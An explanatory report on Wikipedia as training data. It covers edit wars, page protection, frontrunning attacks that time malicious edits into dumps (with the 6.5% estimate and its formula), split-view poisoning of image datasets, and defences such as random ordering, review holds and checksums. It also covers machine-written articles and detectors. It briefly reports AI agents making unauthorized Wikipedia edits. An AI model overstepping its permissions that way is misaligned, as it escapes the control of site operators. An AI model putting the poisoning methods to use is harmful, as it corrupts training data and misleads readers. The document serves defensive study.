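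Outdated statements are probably the most common of the four, because they appear on every news page even when editors do nothing wrong. A copy of El-Sayed's page from October 2026 would have correctly described El-Sayed as a candidate, but by 7 November El-Sayed was a senator-elect. Language editions that update slowly keep such statements for longer. The Urdu page on Article 370 didn't mention the article's revocation when Hickman and colleagues sampled it on 1 September 2019, nearly four weeks after the event.

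Death tolls are a particular problem because a page may repeat the number in several places. More than six months after the 2019 Pulwama attack on an Indian security convoy, the Hindi page gave both 45 and about 40 deaths among the security forces. The Urdu page gave 46 and the English page 40, the figure newspapers used on the first anniversary. During the 2011 earthquake in Japan, the English page also gave contradictory tolls, until one editor added a template, a shared piece of text that let people change the number once and update every mention (MediaShift, 2011).

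### What a revert proves

On a quiet page, such as one about an abbey, a revert is good evidence that someone damaged the text or made a mistake. Few people have strong views about the subject, so editors have little else to revert. Suppose such a page receives 100 edits, five of them vandalism, and editors revert those five plus one honest edit by mistake. Five of the six reverts, or 83%, removed vandalism.

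Suppose a disputed page has the same six reverts, plus an edit war in which each of two sides reverts the other 20 times. Only 5 of the 46 reverts, or 11%, removed vandalism. If one side was right and the other wrong, 20 of the reverts removed the false version and 20 removed the true one. Counting the vandalism as false too, 25 of the 46 reverts, or 54%, removed a falsehood, which is barely better than chance. These numbers are invented, but editors in an edit war do repeatedly revert both versions, so a revert is almost no evidence of whether the reverted version was true.

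The version that survives an edit dispute isn't necessarily accurate either. An English Wikipedia administrator told Hickman and colleagues that conflicts often end when one person gets tired and the other gets their way. Another editor said that a large enough group of biased editors can sometimes ignore the guidelines and establish its own view in an article. A revert shows that one editor objected to a change and had the time to undo it.

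In some disputes, neither side is false. In July 2022, editors fought over how the page "Recession" should define the word, while right-wing commentators accused them of favouring the Biden administration's interpretation. The dispute lasted about two weeks, according to *List of edit wars on Wikipedia*, and ended with an agreement to explain that scholars and ordinary speakers use the term differently. A program that labelled every reverted definition as false would have mistaken a disagreement over usage for a factual error.

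When editors revert a true report because it lacks a source, the revision they restore is missing a fact. A filter that always preferred the restored revision would choose the less informative text. Outdated statements may be corrected without a revert, because an editor who changes "will vote" to "voted" isn't undoing anyone's work.

The absence of a detected revert is weak evidence too. *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* gives an example from the page on George W. Bush, where one editor added a paragraph on 18 May 2009 and another removed it 11 days and 32 edits later. The rest of the page had changed by then, so its full text did not match any earlier revision, and comparing fingerprints would find no revert. Busy pages should have more of these hidden removals, since other edits accumulate quickly.

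### What protection does to a page in the news

Protection prevents much of the crude damage. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), based on interviews with editors of English Wikipedia's articles about the Russia–Ukraine war, found that page protection was central to maintaining them. XiaoXiao-WMF notes that administrators protected a growing number of election-related articles during the 2024 US election. Over the same period, people without accounts made a smaller share of edits, and editors reverted a smaller share of those edits. XiaoXiao-WMF suggests that protection may have caused both changes.

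A revert on a semi-protected page is weaker evidence of vandalism than one on an open page. New and anonymous users can't edit semi-protected pages, so most of the people reverting one another are established editors, whose reverts are more likely to come from disagreements about content.

Full protection stops an edit war by freezing the page. Under Wikipedia's policy, an administrator can protect the current version or go back to one from before the dispute, but should not protect vandalism or defamation. The administrator doesn't have to decide which side is right. Editors have long joked that administrators always protect "the wrong version", because at least one side will object to whichever version is chosen.

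Freezing a disputed page can make its text look settled to someone who compares saved copies. Suppose each side's version is up half the time. Five crawlers that visit at unrelated times will probably save a mixture of the two, and a developer who compares the copies can see that the text is in dispute. If an administrator freezes the page for a week and all five crawlers visit during that week, they save the same version. Each copy still has a 50% chance of containing a particular side's text, but the copies now match, so the developer can't detect the dispute by comparing them.

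A locked page also goes out of date. If an administrator locked the invented page on Wednesday with the sentence "parliament will vote on Thursday", the sentence would remain after the vote until an administrator changed it. Other editors can normally request a correction on the page's talk page. But an Indian editor told Hickman and colleagues about a contentious English article where administrators had also locked the talk page, which is very rare. Most of the Indian editors had already stepped away by then, after a public official threatened one of them with arrest.

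## Can an edit be timed so that an official copy includes it?

Most bad revisions that reach a dump do so by luck. The vandal who added the false arrest to the invented crisis page at 15:31 did not know whether a program would copy the page before the repair at 15:52. Frontrunning means making an edit just before a snapshot so that the copy includes it, even if editors soon repair the page. In a paper posted in 2023 and published at a security conference in 2024, Carlini and colleagues estimated from the 2022 dumps that a timed edit to an English Wikipedia article would have had about a 6.5% chance of getting into a dump. They did not test this by making such edits. Wikimedia has since changed how it makes some of its dumps, so the estimate only partly applies today.

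### Predictable copy times

Vandalism added to a page at a random moment is unlikely to end up in a dump. In 2022 Wikimedia made dumps of English Wikipedia twice a month, or every 365 hours on average. An edit that stays up for 2.5 hours, the average that Carlini and colleagues measured, has about a 0.7% chance of being live when the next dump copies the page.

An edit is more likely to be included if the person making it knows roughly when the dump will copy the article, and the 2022 dumps were regular enough to estimate that time. They started on known dates. Several programs ran in parallel, each reading its own block of articles in order of page number, and the whole process took nearly a day. Its pace changed little from one dump to the next.

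A dump therefore captured different articles at different times. If the programs read one article at 9 a.m. and another at 5 p.m., the dump could miss a 10 a.m. edit to the first but include a 4 p.m. edit to the second. Two articles about the same political crisis could contradict each other in the dump because the programs read them hours apart.

Carlini and colleagues could usually forecast an article's copy time to within about 30 minutes. The dumps don't record when each page was copied, so they checked the forecasts against times they had reconstructed afterwards, with an error of up to 27 minutes on average. Adding the two errors, they concluded that someone could place an edit within about an hour of the true copy time. In their data, 32% of reverted edits lasted longer than an hour.

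The same paper describes split-view poisoning, an attack on image datasets made of links that doesn't depend on such timing. When the owner of a listed website lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different images there. The researchers found that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large sets of captioned images. The buyer controls the website for as long as they pay, while a Wikipedia vandal may have only minutes before someone undoes the edit.

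### Where the 6.5% comes from

A timed edit can fail in two ways. It can come too late, after the program has already read the page, or so early that editors revert it before the program arrives. The estimate combines both:

A(a) = (1/|D|) Σ (1 − rᵢ) × (1 − Lᵢ)

D is the set of articles, and |D| is the number of articles in it. For each article i, rᵢ is the probability that editors revert the edit before the copy. Lᵢ is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 if it comes in time, so a late edit makes the product zero. Σ sums the products for all the articles, and dividing by |D| gives the average. The shift a is how far the edits are moved from the forecast copy times, and it is the same for every article.

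The researchers knew each copy time only as a range, so they used whichever end of the range made success less likely. Suppose a program read an article sometime between noon and 1 p.m. An edit made at 11:30 is in time, but it must last until 1 p.m. to count as a success. If 30% of bad edits last 90 minutes, the article scores 0.30. An edit made at 12:10 scores zero, even though the program might not have read the page until 12:50. If two articles score 0.30 and a third scores zero, the average, A, is 0.20.

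Shifting all the edits earlier means that fewer miss the copy, but it also gives editors more time to revert them. Carlini and colleagues tried a range of shifts and estimated that, with the best one, 6.5% of the edits would end up in the copy.

The 6.5% figure is the success rate for single edits, not the share of Wikipedia that someone could damage. To get bad text into 6.5% of today's 7 million English articles, a person would have to edit all 7 million during the day or so that the dump takes. That is about 80 edits a second, while the site normally gets two.

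A smaller attack is easier to imagine. Carlini and colleagues compare their result with earlier attacks on image models, which needed to alter only about 0.01% of the training data. For English Wikipedia, that would be 700 articles. At a 6.5% success rate, reaching that number would take nearly 11,000 edits, or about 6% of the site's revisions on a normal day, and volunteers would probably notice. It is unclear whether 700 altered articles would affect a language model, since the 0.01% figure comes from image models.

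### Reasons to doubt the number

Nobody has tested the estimate on the real site. Carlini and colleagues made no edits and worked only from published files. They told researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. They also looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains to poison image datasets and found none. They report no similar search for frontrunning, so there is no good evidence on whether anyone has done it.

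The 6.5% figure is too high because the formula leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast an account can edit and its blocking of accounts that vandalize. The formula also treats every article as open to editing, although administrators protect many of the political pages that a propagandist would most want to change. The researchers admit that they "cheat" by choosing the best value of *a* after seeing the results. They don't consider this a serious problem, because someone with more past dumps to study could probably find a good value in advance.

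Other choices make the estimate too low. The cautious treatment of copy times excludes many edits that would have succeeded. The estimate also counts only one attempt per article, and repeated attempts would give an edit more chances to be live when the page is copied. However, they would also attract attention, and an administrator might protect the page after the second or third.

The best result of 6.5% seems very conservative given the paper's own revert data. About a tenth of the reverted edits lasted more than a day, which is long enough to be in a dump with hardly any timing. The researchers probably searched only among edits made close to the copy time, where the cautious bounds reject the most.

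It is also hard to say how much the timing adds. A timed edit's 6.5% chance of being included is about nine times the 0.7% chance of an untimed one, but the 0.7% assumes an average of 2.5 hours, which is a minimum. If the true average were 17 hours, an untimed edit would have a 4.7% chance, and timing it would add only 1.8 percentage points.

### Smaller wikis

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset that developers use to train multilingual models. The success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of the 35 wikis were easier to poison than the English one.

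The main reason was that dumps of small wikis are more predictable. They finish sooner, which leaves less room for error in estimating when a program reads a given page. Small wikis also change less between dumps, so the dumps run at a steadier pace. Spanish and Italian Wikipedia, which are large, had rates close to English Wikipedia's.

A low score didn't necessarily mean that a wiki was safe. When a wiki had few edits, the researchers had less data for reconstructing the copy times, so their ranges were wider. The formula always uses the less favourable end of the range, so wider ranges produce lower scores. The researchers give this as the reason for the very low scores of some small wikis, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones.

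Searching edit comments for reverts also worked less well in other languages, since none of the researchers actively contributed to any Wikipedia. They found only some of the reverts, often automated ones, which tend to be the fastest. Hickman and colleagues found median revert times of more than two months on two Hindi pages about Kashmir, so a bad edit there could easily have lasted through one or two dumps even if nobody had timed it.

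These results matter more than the size of the wikis suggests, because developers of multilingual models often rely heavily on Wikipedia. Google trained multilingual BERT entirely on the 104 largest Wikipedias. When a language has little other text online, a bad page makes up a larger share of the training data in that language.

### Reading pages in random order

The success of frontrunning depends on how long a bad edit has to survive before the copy is made. Carlini and colleagues propose two ways a publisher such as Wikimedia could lengthen that time.

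One defense is to read the articles in random order over a long period. Someone who wanted to damage a particular page wouldn't know when to edit it and would have to keep the bad text up throughout. If the period is 24 hours and bad edits are reverted after 2.5 hours on average, a bad edit would be live for about 10% of the period (2.5/24), so about 90% of pages would be protected.

The 10% failure rate of this defence can't be compared directly with the attack's 6.5% success rate, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the defence makes things worse. The 6.5% includes all the cautious assumptions about timing, while the 10% assumes that every bad edit lasts exactly the average time. The effect is clearer for someone who knows the copy time exactly and edits the page seconds before. That person would almost always succeed against a dump with a fixed order, but only about one time in ten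 against one with a random order.

Reading pages in random order does little against edits that last a day or more. It also doesn't reduce the vandalism that reaches a dump by accident, because the order doesn't change what share of the time a page is vandalized. Carlini and colleagues add that the protection would be weaker against someone who used several accounts to restore the bad text after each revert.

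### Holding the copy for a day

The other proposal is to copy each page, wait, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. A program that copied the invented crisis page at 15:40 would pick up the false claim of an arrest. During a one-day hold, it would find the 15:52 revert and restore the accurate text before publication.

Based on the revert times in the researchers' data, giving editors a day instead of 5 minutes to revert vandalism before it is copied would cut the share that survives from 50% to 10%. Unlike copying pages in random order, this delay also removes vandalism that wasn't timed to the copy.

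The publisher would have to accept corrections only from trusted editors. Otherwise a vandal could use the hold to delete good text from the copy, and nobody would have time to restore it. But in an edit war, both sides may include experienced editors, and the held copy would keep whichever side's revert the publisher happened to trust.

The 10% that survive are also the hardest to catch, such as plausible falsehoods on pages that few people watch. Carlini and colleagues expect that attackers would move to quiet articles or to languages with fewer moderators. They also warn about edits that look acceptable to human reviewers but are designed to affect a model.

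A held copy of a news page may also be out of date. It is at least a day old when it comes out, so the invented page might still say that parliament will vote on Thursday after the vote is over. A publisher could include updates from trusted editors as well as reverts, but nobody would have had time to review the newest updates. Dataset builders can use a page's edit history to apply their own hold without waiting for Wikimedia to settle this.

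### The 2026 change to the dumps

In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation ended the mid-month dumps and began publishing dumps from a new system. Some users found out about the new schedule when the dump they expected on 20 January didn't start. One complained on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker, that the change had broken their software. A staff member agreed that the Foundation should have announced the change first.

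The new exports come from a copy of every wiki's edit history that the Foundation updates daily, whereas the old system read the pages afresh for each dump. The Foundation made this change mainly to improve reliability. Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) lists the aims as guaranteeing a level of service and turning off the old XML export. The Foundation's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* reports that the old process often skipped revisions because of software errors. These plans don't mention frontrunning, a random reading order or a review period.

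The old system is still running. The Foundation deprecated two of its XML products, the one with the current version of every page and the one with the full history, but it has no plan to remove a third, pages-articles, which contains the articles and templates without the talk pages. Many existing tools read this file, and it is a common starting point for training sets. A later copy of Wikimedia's downloads page labels the old XML dumps as deprecated without exempting pages-articles, and still describes the dumps as monthly.

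The table compares the conditions behind the 6.5% estimate with the two systems as they stood after the change.

| Condition in 2022 | Old pages-articles file | New exports |
|---|---|---|
| Dumps start on known dates | Still true, but once a month | True, once a month |
| Programs read live pages in order of page number | No announced change | No, the text comes from the stored history |
| The pace is steady enough to forecast | No published measurement since 2022 | The old method doesn't apply |
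| Nobody reviews the text before release | Still true | Still true |
| Later repairs don't change a published file | Still true | Still true |

The 6.5% estimate is therefore a reasonable but ageing rough guide to the old file. It can't be applied to the new exports, because it depends on predicting when a program reads each live page. No estimate appears to have been published for the new system, and the change could have made timing an edit harder or easier.

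Moving to one dump a month halves the number of copies that a bad edit can get into. For an untimed edit that lasts 2.5 hours, the chance of reaching a dump falls from about 0.7% to 0.3%. But a bad revision that does get in now stays in the newest official dump for a month.

The Wikimedia Foundation closely checks that its stored history is complete. *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review* reports that in August 2025 the history had about 7.4 billion revisions and roughly 3.1 million that were missing or didn't match the live database, which made it 99.96% complete. If the invented page's revision 504 were missing, these checks would find the gap and fetch the revision, including its false claim about an arrest. An archive should contain vandalism along with everything else, so the 99.96% figure doesn't measure how many articles are sound.

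### Why a checksum can't detect a bad page

The new exports also come with SHA-256 checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different code. Anyone who downloads an export can recompute the code and compare it with the published one. Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) explains that SHA-256 replaces two older methods because nobody has broken it yet. The Foundation creates the list of codes only after a wiki's export has succeeded, so the list's presence also shows that the export is complete.

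Comparing checksums detects damaged downloads and changes made to the file after publication, but frontrunning happens before then. If an export includes the invented page with the false arrest, the Foundation computes the checksum from a file that already contains the claim. Every intact download will match that checksum, while a copy from which a developer had deleted the false sentence would fail the check.

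Checksums do stop split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer can compute a checksum from the original picture before anyone replaces it. The maintainers of six of the image datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now publish checksums. However, even a harmless change to a picture breaks the match. In one set of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, which websites had changed.

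The conference's reviewers complained that the paper's attacks work only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked it. The complaint is fair for split-view poisoning, which this protection prevents when people use it, but not for frontrunning, because a dump with correct checksums can still include the malicious edit.

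### Official advice

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) treats both split-view poisoning and frontrunning as viable threats that do not require great sophistication. NSA and five other government agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued this joint guidance in May 2025, mainly for organizations that use AI systems in their daily work.

The guidance takes its account of Wikipedia from Carlini and colleagues but misreports a figure. It warns that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", which presents the success rate of single edits as the share of Wikipedia that could be damaged. It also describes the dumps as twice-monthly, which stopped being true eight months later.

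The agencies recommend that publishers read pages in a random order or freeze edits until reviewers have checked them, and they acknowledge that both methods need trusted people who can recognize a malicious edit. The freeze should apply to the copy and not to the live page, because locking a live news page would prevent the corrections the publisher is waiting for.

According to the NSA guidance, dataset users should accept only snapshots that "a trusted party" has verified. This is hard to follow for Wikipedia because the Foundation's checksums verify only the files, so users must judge the accuracy of the articles themselves. The agencies also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data is free of known compromised material. A supplier could honestly certify this even if its data contained a hoax that nobody had noticed yet.

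Some of the advice would work poorly for current events. The guidance treats abrupt changes in an AI system's data as a more likely sign of attack than gradual ones. But a page about a resignation or an election can change completely within an hour because the facts have changed, and a patient propagandist may prefer small edits over several weeks.

Web crawls are harder to protect, because no trusted curator checks the pages and no original version exists to compare them with. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, such as by accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This would need care with Wikipedia text, because republished copies can put one false sentence at dozens of web addresses when it has only one source. A dataset builder would first have to identify the copies and count them as one source.

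The agencies advise organizations that can't check web-crawled data to avoid it until better safeguards exist. A company that trains a small model for its own use might be able to follow this advice, but Olmo 3's developers could hardly have done so, since nearly all of the model's training documents came from Common Crawl.

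## How much wiki text is written by language models, and why is it harder to remove?

The proposals for protecting dumps rely on someone reverting a bad edit within a day or so. That often doesn't happen when the text comes from a language model. An editor, usually meaning to help, pastes in a chatbot's answer that is grammatical, neutral in tone and full of footnotes. Other editors can't tell whether the footnotes support the claims until they open the sources.

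### Counting machine-written articles

In the first careful count, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) examined 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They used two programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars. They set each detector to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people were writing with language models. At that setting, GPTZero flagged 5.36% of the new articles. Subtracting the expected false alarms leaves 4.36%, which is a lower bound because it excludes machine-written articles that the detectors missed. The shares for German, French and Italian were lower, but both tools work best in English.

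GPTZero flagged 156 of the English articles and Binoculars flagged 96, including 45 that both flagged. No older article was flagged by both, so the two detectors' false alarms were probably unrelated. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many machine-written articles GPTZero missed. Subtracting the expected false alarms from Binoculars' total leaves about 66 machine-written articles, and GPTZero flagged only 45 of those. If GPTZero missed a third of all machine-written articles, the true share was about 6%. The share may be higher still, because text that one detector misses is more likely to be missed by the other.

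The researchers then read the histories of the 45 articles. Eight promoted businesses, websites or other organizations, and eight pushed a view on divisive political subjects. One editor changed the outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and within an hour created a new machine-written article about the fighting. Moderators later deleted the article and banned the editor for using sockpuppets. Two other articles took sides on JD Vance and Volodymyr Zelensky.

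Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, covers a narrower group. Wiki Education is a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit, and its programs bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. Its staff used Pangram, another commercial detector, to check all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%), all created after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the flagged share rose each term.

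These percentages cover only new pages, and roughly 600,000 of English Wikipedia's 7 million articles are newer than ChatGPT. If models wrote 10% of those and editors deleted none, machine-written articles would make up about 0.9% of the total. This estimate excludes machine-written text that people have added to older articles, for which there seems to be no good estimate.

### Detector errors

Wiki Education's figures depend on Pangram's accuracy, on which the evidence is mixed. Jabarian and Imas (2025), cited in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), tested four detectors. Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives, even after "humanizer" software had reworded the text to disguise it.

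*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found more misses in academic writing. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram missed 13.5% of the texts labelled as AI-written and GPTZero missed 38.4%. If Pangram misses the same share of AI-written wiki articles and raises no false alarms, Wiki Education's measured share of 5.8% implies a true share of about 6.7%. Pangram also flagged 80% of the texts in the study's "refine" category, so it may flag AI copyediting as well as AI drafting.

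Detector performance also depends on how the test text was generated. *WETBench* (2025) notes that earlier studies of Wikipedia mostly asked a model to write about a topic from a simple prompt. It used more specific editing tasks in three languages, which produced text closer to human writing, and every family of detectors it tested struggled with that text.

Wiki Education found Pangram very accurate on ordinary paragraphs, though it raised false alarms on bibliographies and outlines. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), Wiki Education's mid-year update, acknowledges that the organization has no good way to assess how much machine-written text Pangram misses. Wiki Education also gets the service from Pangram for free, so its endorsement isn't fully independent.

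Human judges vary even more. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, written by Wikipedia volunteers who find and repair machine-written text, cites research in which heavy users of language models identified such text correctly about 90% of the time, while people who rarely used them did little better than chance. The guide concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. But the share of tags that are wrong also depends on how common machine-written pages are. Suppose models wrote 150 of 1,000 new pages, and an expert judges 90% of each kind correctly. The expert will tag 135 machine-written pages and 85 human ones, so almost four in ten tags will be wrong. An expert who checks only pages that already look suspicious should do better.

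### Real sources that don't support the text

Only 7% of the 178 flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist, fewer than Wiki Education's staff had expected. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the claims. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

These results don't show how many of the claims were false, because a claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it. Wiki Education also doesn't report the same check for articles that Pangram didn't flag, and students can cite badly without a chatbot's help. Still, ordinary carelessness is unlikely to explain articles in which almost every citation fails the check.

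On the invented crisis page, an editor might ask a chatbot to add some background. The chatbot could write that the finance minister had urged the prime minister to stay, and cite a real newspaper report about the resignation that doesn't mention the finance minister. A patroller who glances at the edit sees sober prose and a link to a respectable newspaper. The patroller would be more likely to do a quick search on the false arrest claim, since every news site would be covering a real arrest.

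Removing such text also takes more work than removing vandalism, which an editor can undo with a revert. An article that a model wrote from scratch has no good revision to restore, so someone has to check each sentence against its source, then rewrite the article, cut it down or propose deletion. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing the 178 articles. When they proposed some for deletion because the content was entirely made up, other editors removed several of the deletion notices.

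Text written by a language model may stay on a page even after editors notice problems with it. Most of the 45 articles that Brooks and colleagues examined had a warning, such as a notice that the page cited no sources, but a warning doesn't remove the text. According to the AI Cleanup guide, editors also commonly correct errors in a passage again and again without realizing that a chatbot wrote it. The page becomes somewhat more accurate, but the remaining errors become harder to trace.

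This text survives so long that copies of the wiki are very likely to include it. Some of the 178 articles had probably been online for about two years when the review began, so every dump from that period would have included them. Fluent, well-formatted text also tends to pass the quality filters that dataset builders use.

### Signs that editors look for

The clearest signs that a chatbot wrote a passage are remarks to its user, such as a note that the requested article follows or a mention of when its training ended. Editors also look for stock phrases like "stands as a testament", curly quotation marks, heavy use of bold type, and Markdown, which chatbots use for formatting and Wikipedia doesn't.

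People use many of these phrases too. The AI Cleanup guide tells editors to find the edit that added a suspicious passage and check that it dates from 2023 or later, because such passages are "startlingly often" older. The signs also change with each generation of models. "Delve" suggests text from 2023 or early 2024 and is less useful for finding newer text.

Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing warns that polished text may have none of the visible defects and still contain the deeper ones. An editor who removes the bold type and stock phrases without checking the footnotes makes the passage harder for the next editor to identify as AI-written.

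Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, writes in *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that editors used to judge how far to trust a stranger partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. Anyone can now get such writing from a chatbot, and propagandists can also get the neutral tone that once took them real effort.

Checking citations is slower, but machine-written text is less likely to get past it. Volunteers now check edit histories and sources as well as looking for stock phrases, according to 林 (2026), *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, a Taiwanese news report on IEEE Spectrum's 21 October 2026 interview with Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of AI Cleanup. In an article about a beetle called *Estola albosignata*, they found a machine-written passage that cited one German and one French source, both real but irrelevant. The French one was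 about a different organism. Another volunteer has built a tool that compares claims with their sources, but Lebleu said that it makes mistakes too.

### English Wikipedia's rules

English Wikipedia has tightened its rules in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Administrators may quickly delete articles that are obviously machine-written and unreviewed |
| December 2025 | An edit filter starts checking for possible machine-written text |
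| March 2026 | A guideline bans the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text |
| By June 2026 | Editors may remove contributions in bulk if the person who made them has a history of AI use |
| September 2026 | Another filter checks for citations that a chatbot may have supplied, and the editing software warns people who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata |

Deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* summarizes the August 2025 rule, which lets administrators skip the discussion if the page contains a chatbot's remarks to its user or has made-up or irrelevant citations. A high detector score isn't enough. The rule therefore covers articles pasted in by people who didn't read them, but misses most of the articles that Wiki Education found, because their sources were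 real and relevant.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, adopted in March 2026, goes much further but has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules. Style alone can't justify sanctions against an editor, since some people's own writing resembles a chatbot's.

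The translation exception has already caused trouble. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association, which pays contractors, mostly in poorer countries, to translate articles. Wikipedia editors found that the association had told contractors to paste articles into popular chatbots. It also told them not to change content without checking the chatbot's output, but the translations still contained errors.

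Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content shifts the work of checking from editors who remove text to those who restore it. If an editor has a history of AI use, others may revert that person's similar contributions without reviewing each one. They may also propose deleting pages that the person wrote almost alone, and an administrator can delete these after five days if nobody objects. Anyone can restore the text, but must first check it against its sources.

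The main argument for strict rules is that a chatbot can produce in a minute what takes a volunteer hours to verify. A rule that requires volunteers to disprove each claim therefore favours whoever pastes the most text. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales has also argued that the models aren't reliable enough. In June 2026, he said that newer models invent less but that the problem is still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

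Opponents worry about losing useful work and punishing innocent people. In 2023, editors considered a ban too harsh because language models helped some of them work faster. Some of the flagged articles that Brooks and colleagues read were well structured and well sourced, and their writers apparently knew the subject and used a model as a writing aid. In the forum thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience reports being falsely accused over an article that was mostly the editor's own work, and a "bruising" attempt to get the mistake corrected. This is one person's account of an ongoing dispute, but such errors are inevitable when so many accusations start from writing style.

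The case for a ban also depends on what models can do, which changes quickly. Wiki Education cautioned that its 2025 findings might not hold through 2026. At its September 2026 panel, Ross said that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but still usually fail to match a specific claim to a specific source. If future models can match claims to sources reliably, the argument for banning drafts will be weaker.

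There is little evidence yet that the rules have worked, but Wiki Education has better evidence for its own measures. In autumn 2025, it began checking participants' edits almost immediately and emailing participants when Pangram flagged their text. Based on the earlier trend, staff had expected about 25% of participants to add machine-written text to live articles, but only 5% did. The flagged share of student text, including text on practice pages, also fell from its spring 2025 peak to just above 10%. However, there was no comparison group, and some students may have learned to disguise machine-written text.

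AI agents have also tried to edit pages themselves. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that in October 2026 the Foundation disclosed that OpenAI agents had made unauthorized edits, which never went live.

### Small editions and machine translation

Some Wikipedia editions contained large amounts of automatic text well before ChatGPT. Brooks and colleagues note that the Cebuano and Swedish editions contain millions of pages made by automatic methods. A simple bot can turn a database of villages or insects into thousands of short articles using one template. Such pages may be accurate, but they teach a language model little except the template. More advanced programs aren't limited to templates. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of 51 papers on automated Wikipedia writing, concludes that programs can produce every kind of content found in articles, though rarely all of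 it at once.

Other articles come from translation. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles across many editions for signs that they came from bots or Wikipedia's translation tool. In Swahili, 44 of 106 articles (41.5%) showed such signs, compared with 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese and 7% or less in most European editions. The study covered only articles on selected concepts, so these shares don't describe whole editions. The researchers identified bots by their usernames and counted every article made with the translation tool, including any that a fluent speaker had corrected.

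In the worst cases, almost nobody who edits the wiki speaks its language. In 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that Kenneth Wehr, who managed Greenlandic Wikipedia, had asked for its closure because people who didn't know Greenlandic had filled it with poor machine translations.

Multilingual models rely heavily on Wikipedia, so they learn from these pages too. A translation model trained on bad translations may produce more of them, which well-meaning editors then add to the same wiki. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on translated text may lack local knowledge as well as natural phrasing, because a translation contains only what the original author thought worth including. Its experiments used small models and translations into English. The researchers think the effects may be stronger in languages that translation software handles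 badly.

Translation can also preserve a bad revision of a news page. If someone translated the invented crisis page at 15:40, the new article would include the false arrest. The 15:52 revert would fix only the original. Nobody may check the translation for months, and a copy of the smaller wiki would have no revert in its history to signal the error.

*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, notes that policies on language models have developed unevenly across editions and that German Wikipedia has considered a complete ban. It also cites research showing that language models make complex editing tasks easier to attempt, but that editors must still check the results, which newcomers often don't yet have the experience to do. Small wikis have the fewest people to do that checking.

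### When models learn from other models' text

If a model writes a wiki article and a later model trains on it, the later model also trains on the first one's mistakes. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each model trains on its predecessors' output for many generations, the models can gradually lose rare words and facts and eventually produce nonsense. They called this model collapse.

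The result depends on whether the human text is kept. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models didn't collapse if each generation's output was added to the original data instead of replacing it. Wikipedia is closer to the case where output is added, since most of its articles predate ChatGPT and remain available. Collapse is a less immediate worry for English Wikipedia than unsupported claims. The risk of collapse is greater for a language whose wiki consists largely of machine translations.

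AI text is already common on the wider web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares pages in Common Crawl by language. In August 2026, the estimated share of pages with text written or edited by AI was 12.7 percentage points higher among English-only pages than among bilingual ones, up from 2.2 points in February 2023. This implies that at least 12.7% of the English-only pages contained such text. Other estimates count different things. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of the active web is synthetic, and a study by the marketing company Ahrefs that found some AI-generated material in 74.2% of newly published pages. As with Wikipedia, the share is higher among new pages than among all pages.

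Satharasi and Iyengar also measured how similar English Wikipedia articles in Common Crawl were to one another from 2013 to 2025. The similarity rose steadily even before language models were in wide use. They suggest that older translation software was responsible, but they didn't test this. Rising similarity isn't by itself evidence that models are learning from each other.

A faster version of the loop involves no training. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and Ross says they pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated a model whose searches returned pages it had written. Its answers became less varied even when only one of the retrieved pages was its own, and it cited its own pages more often than the original ones.

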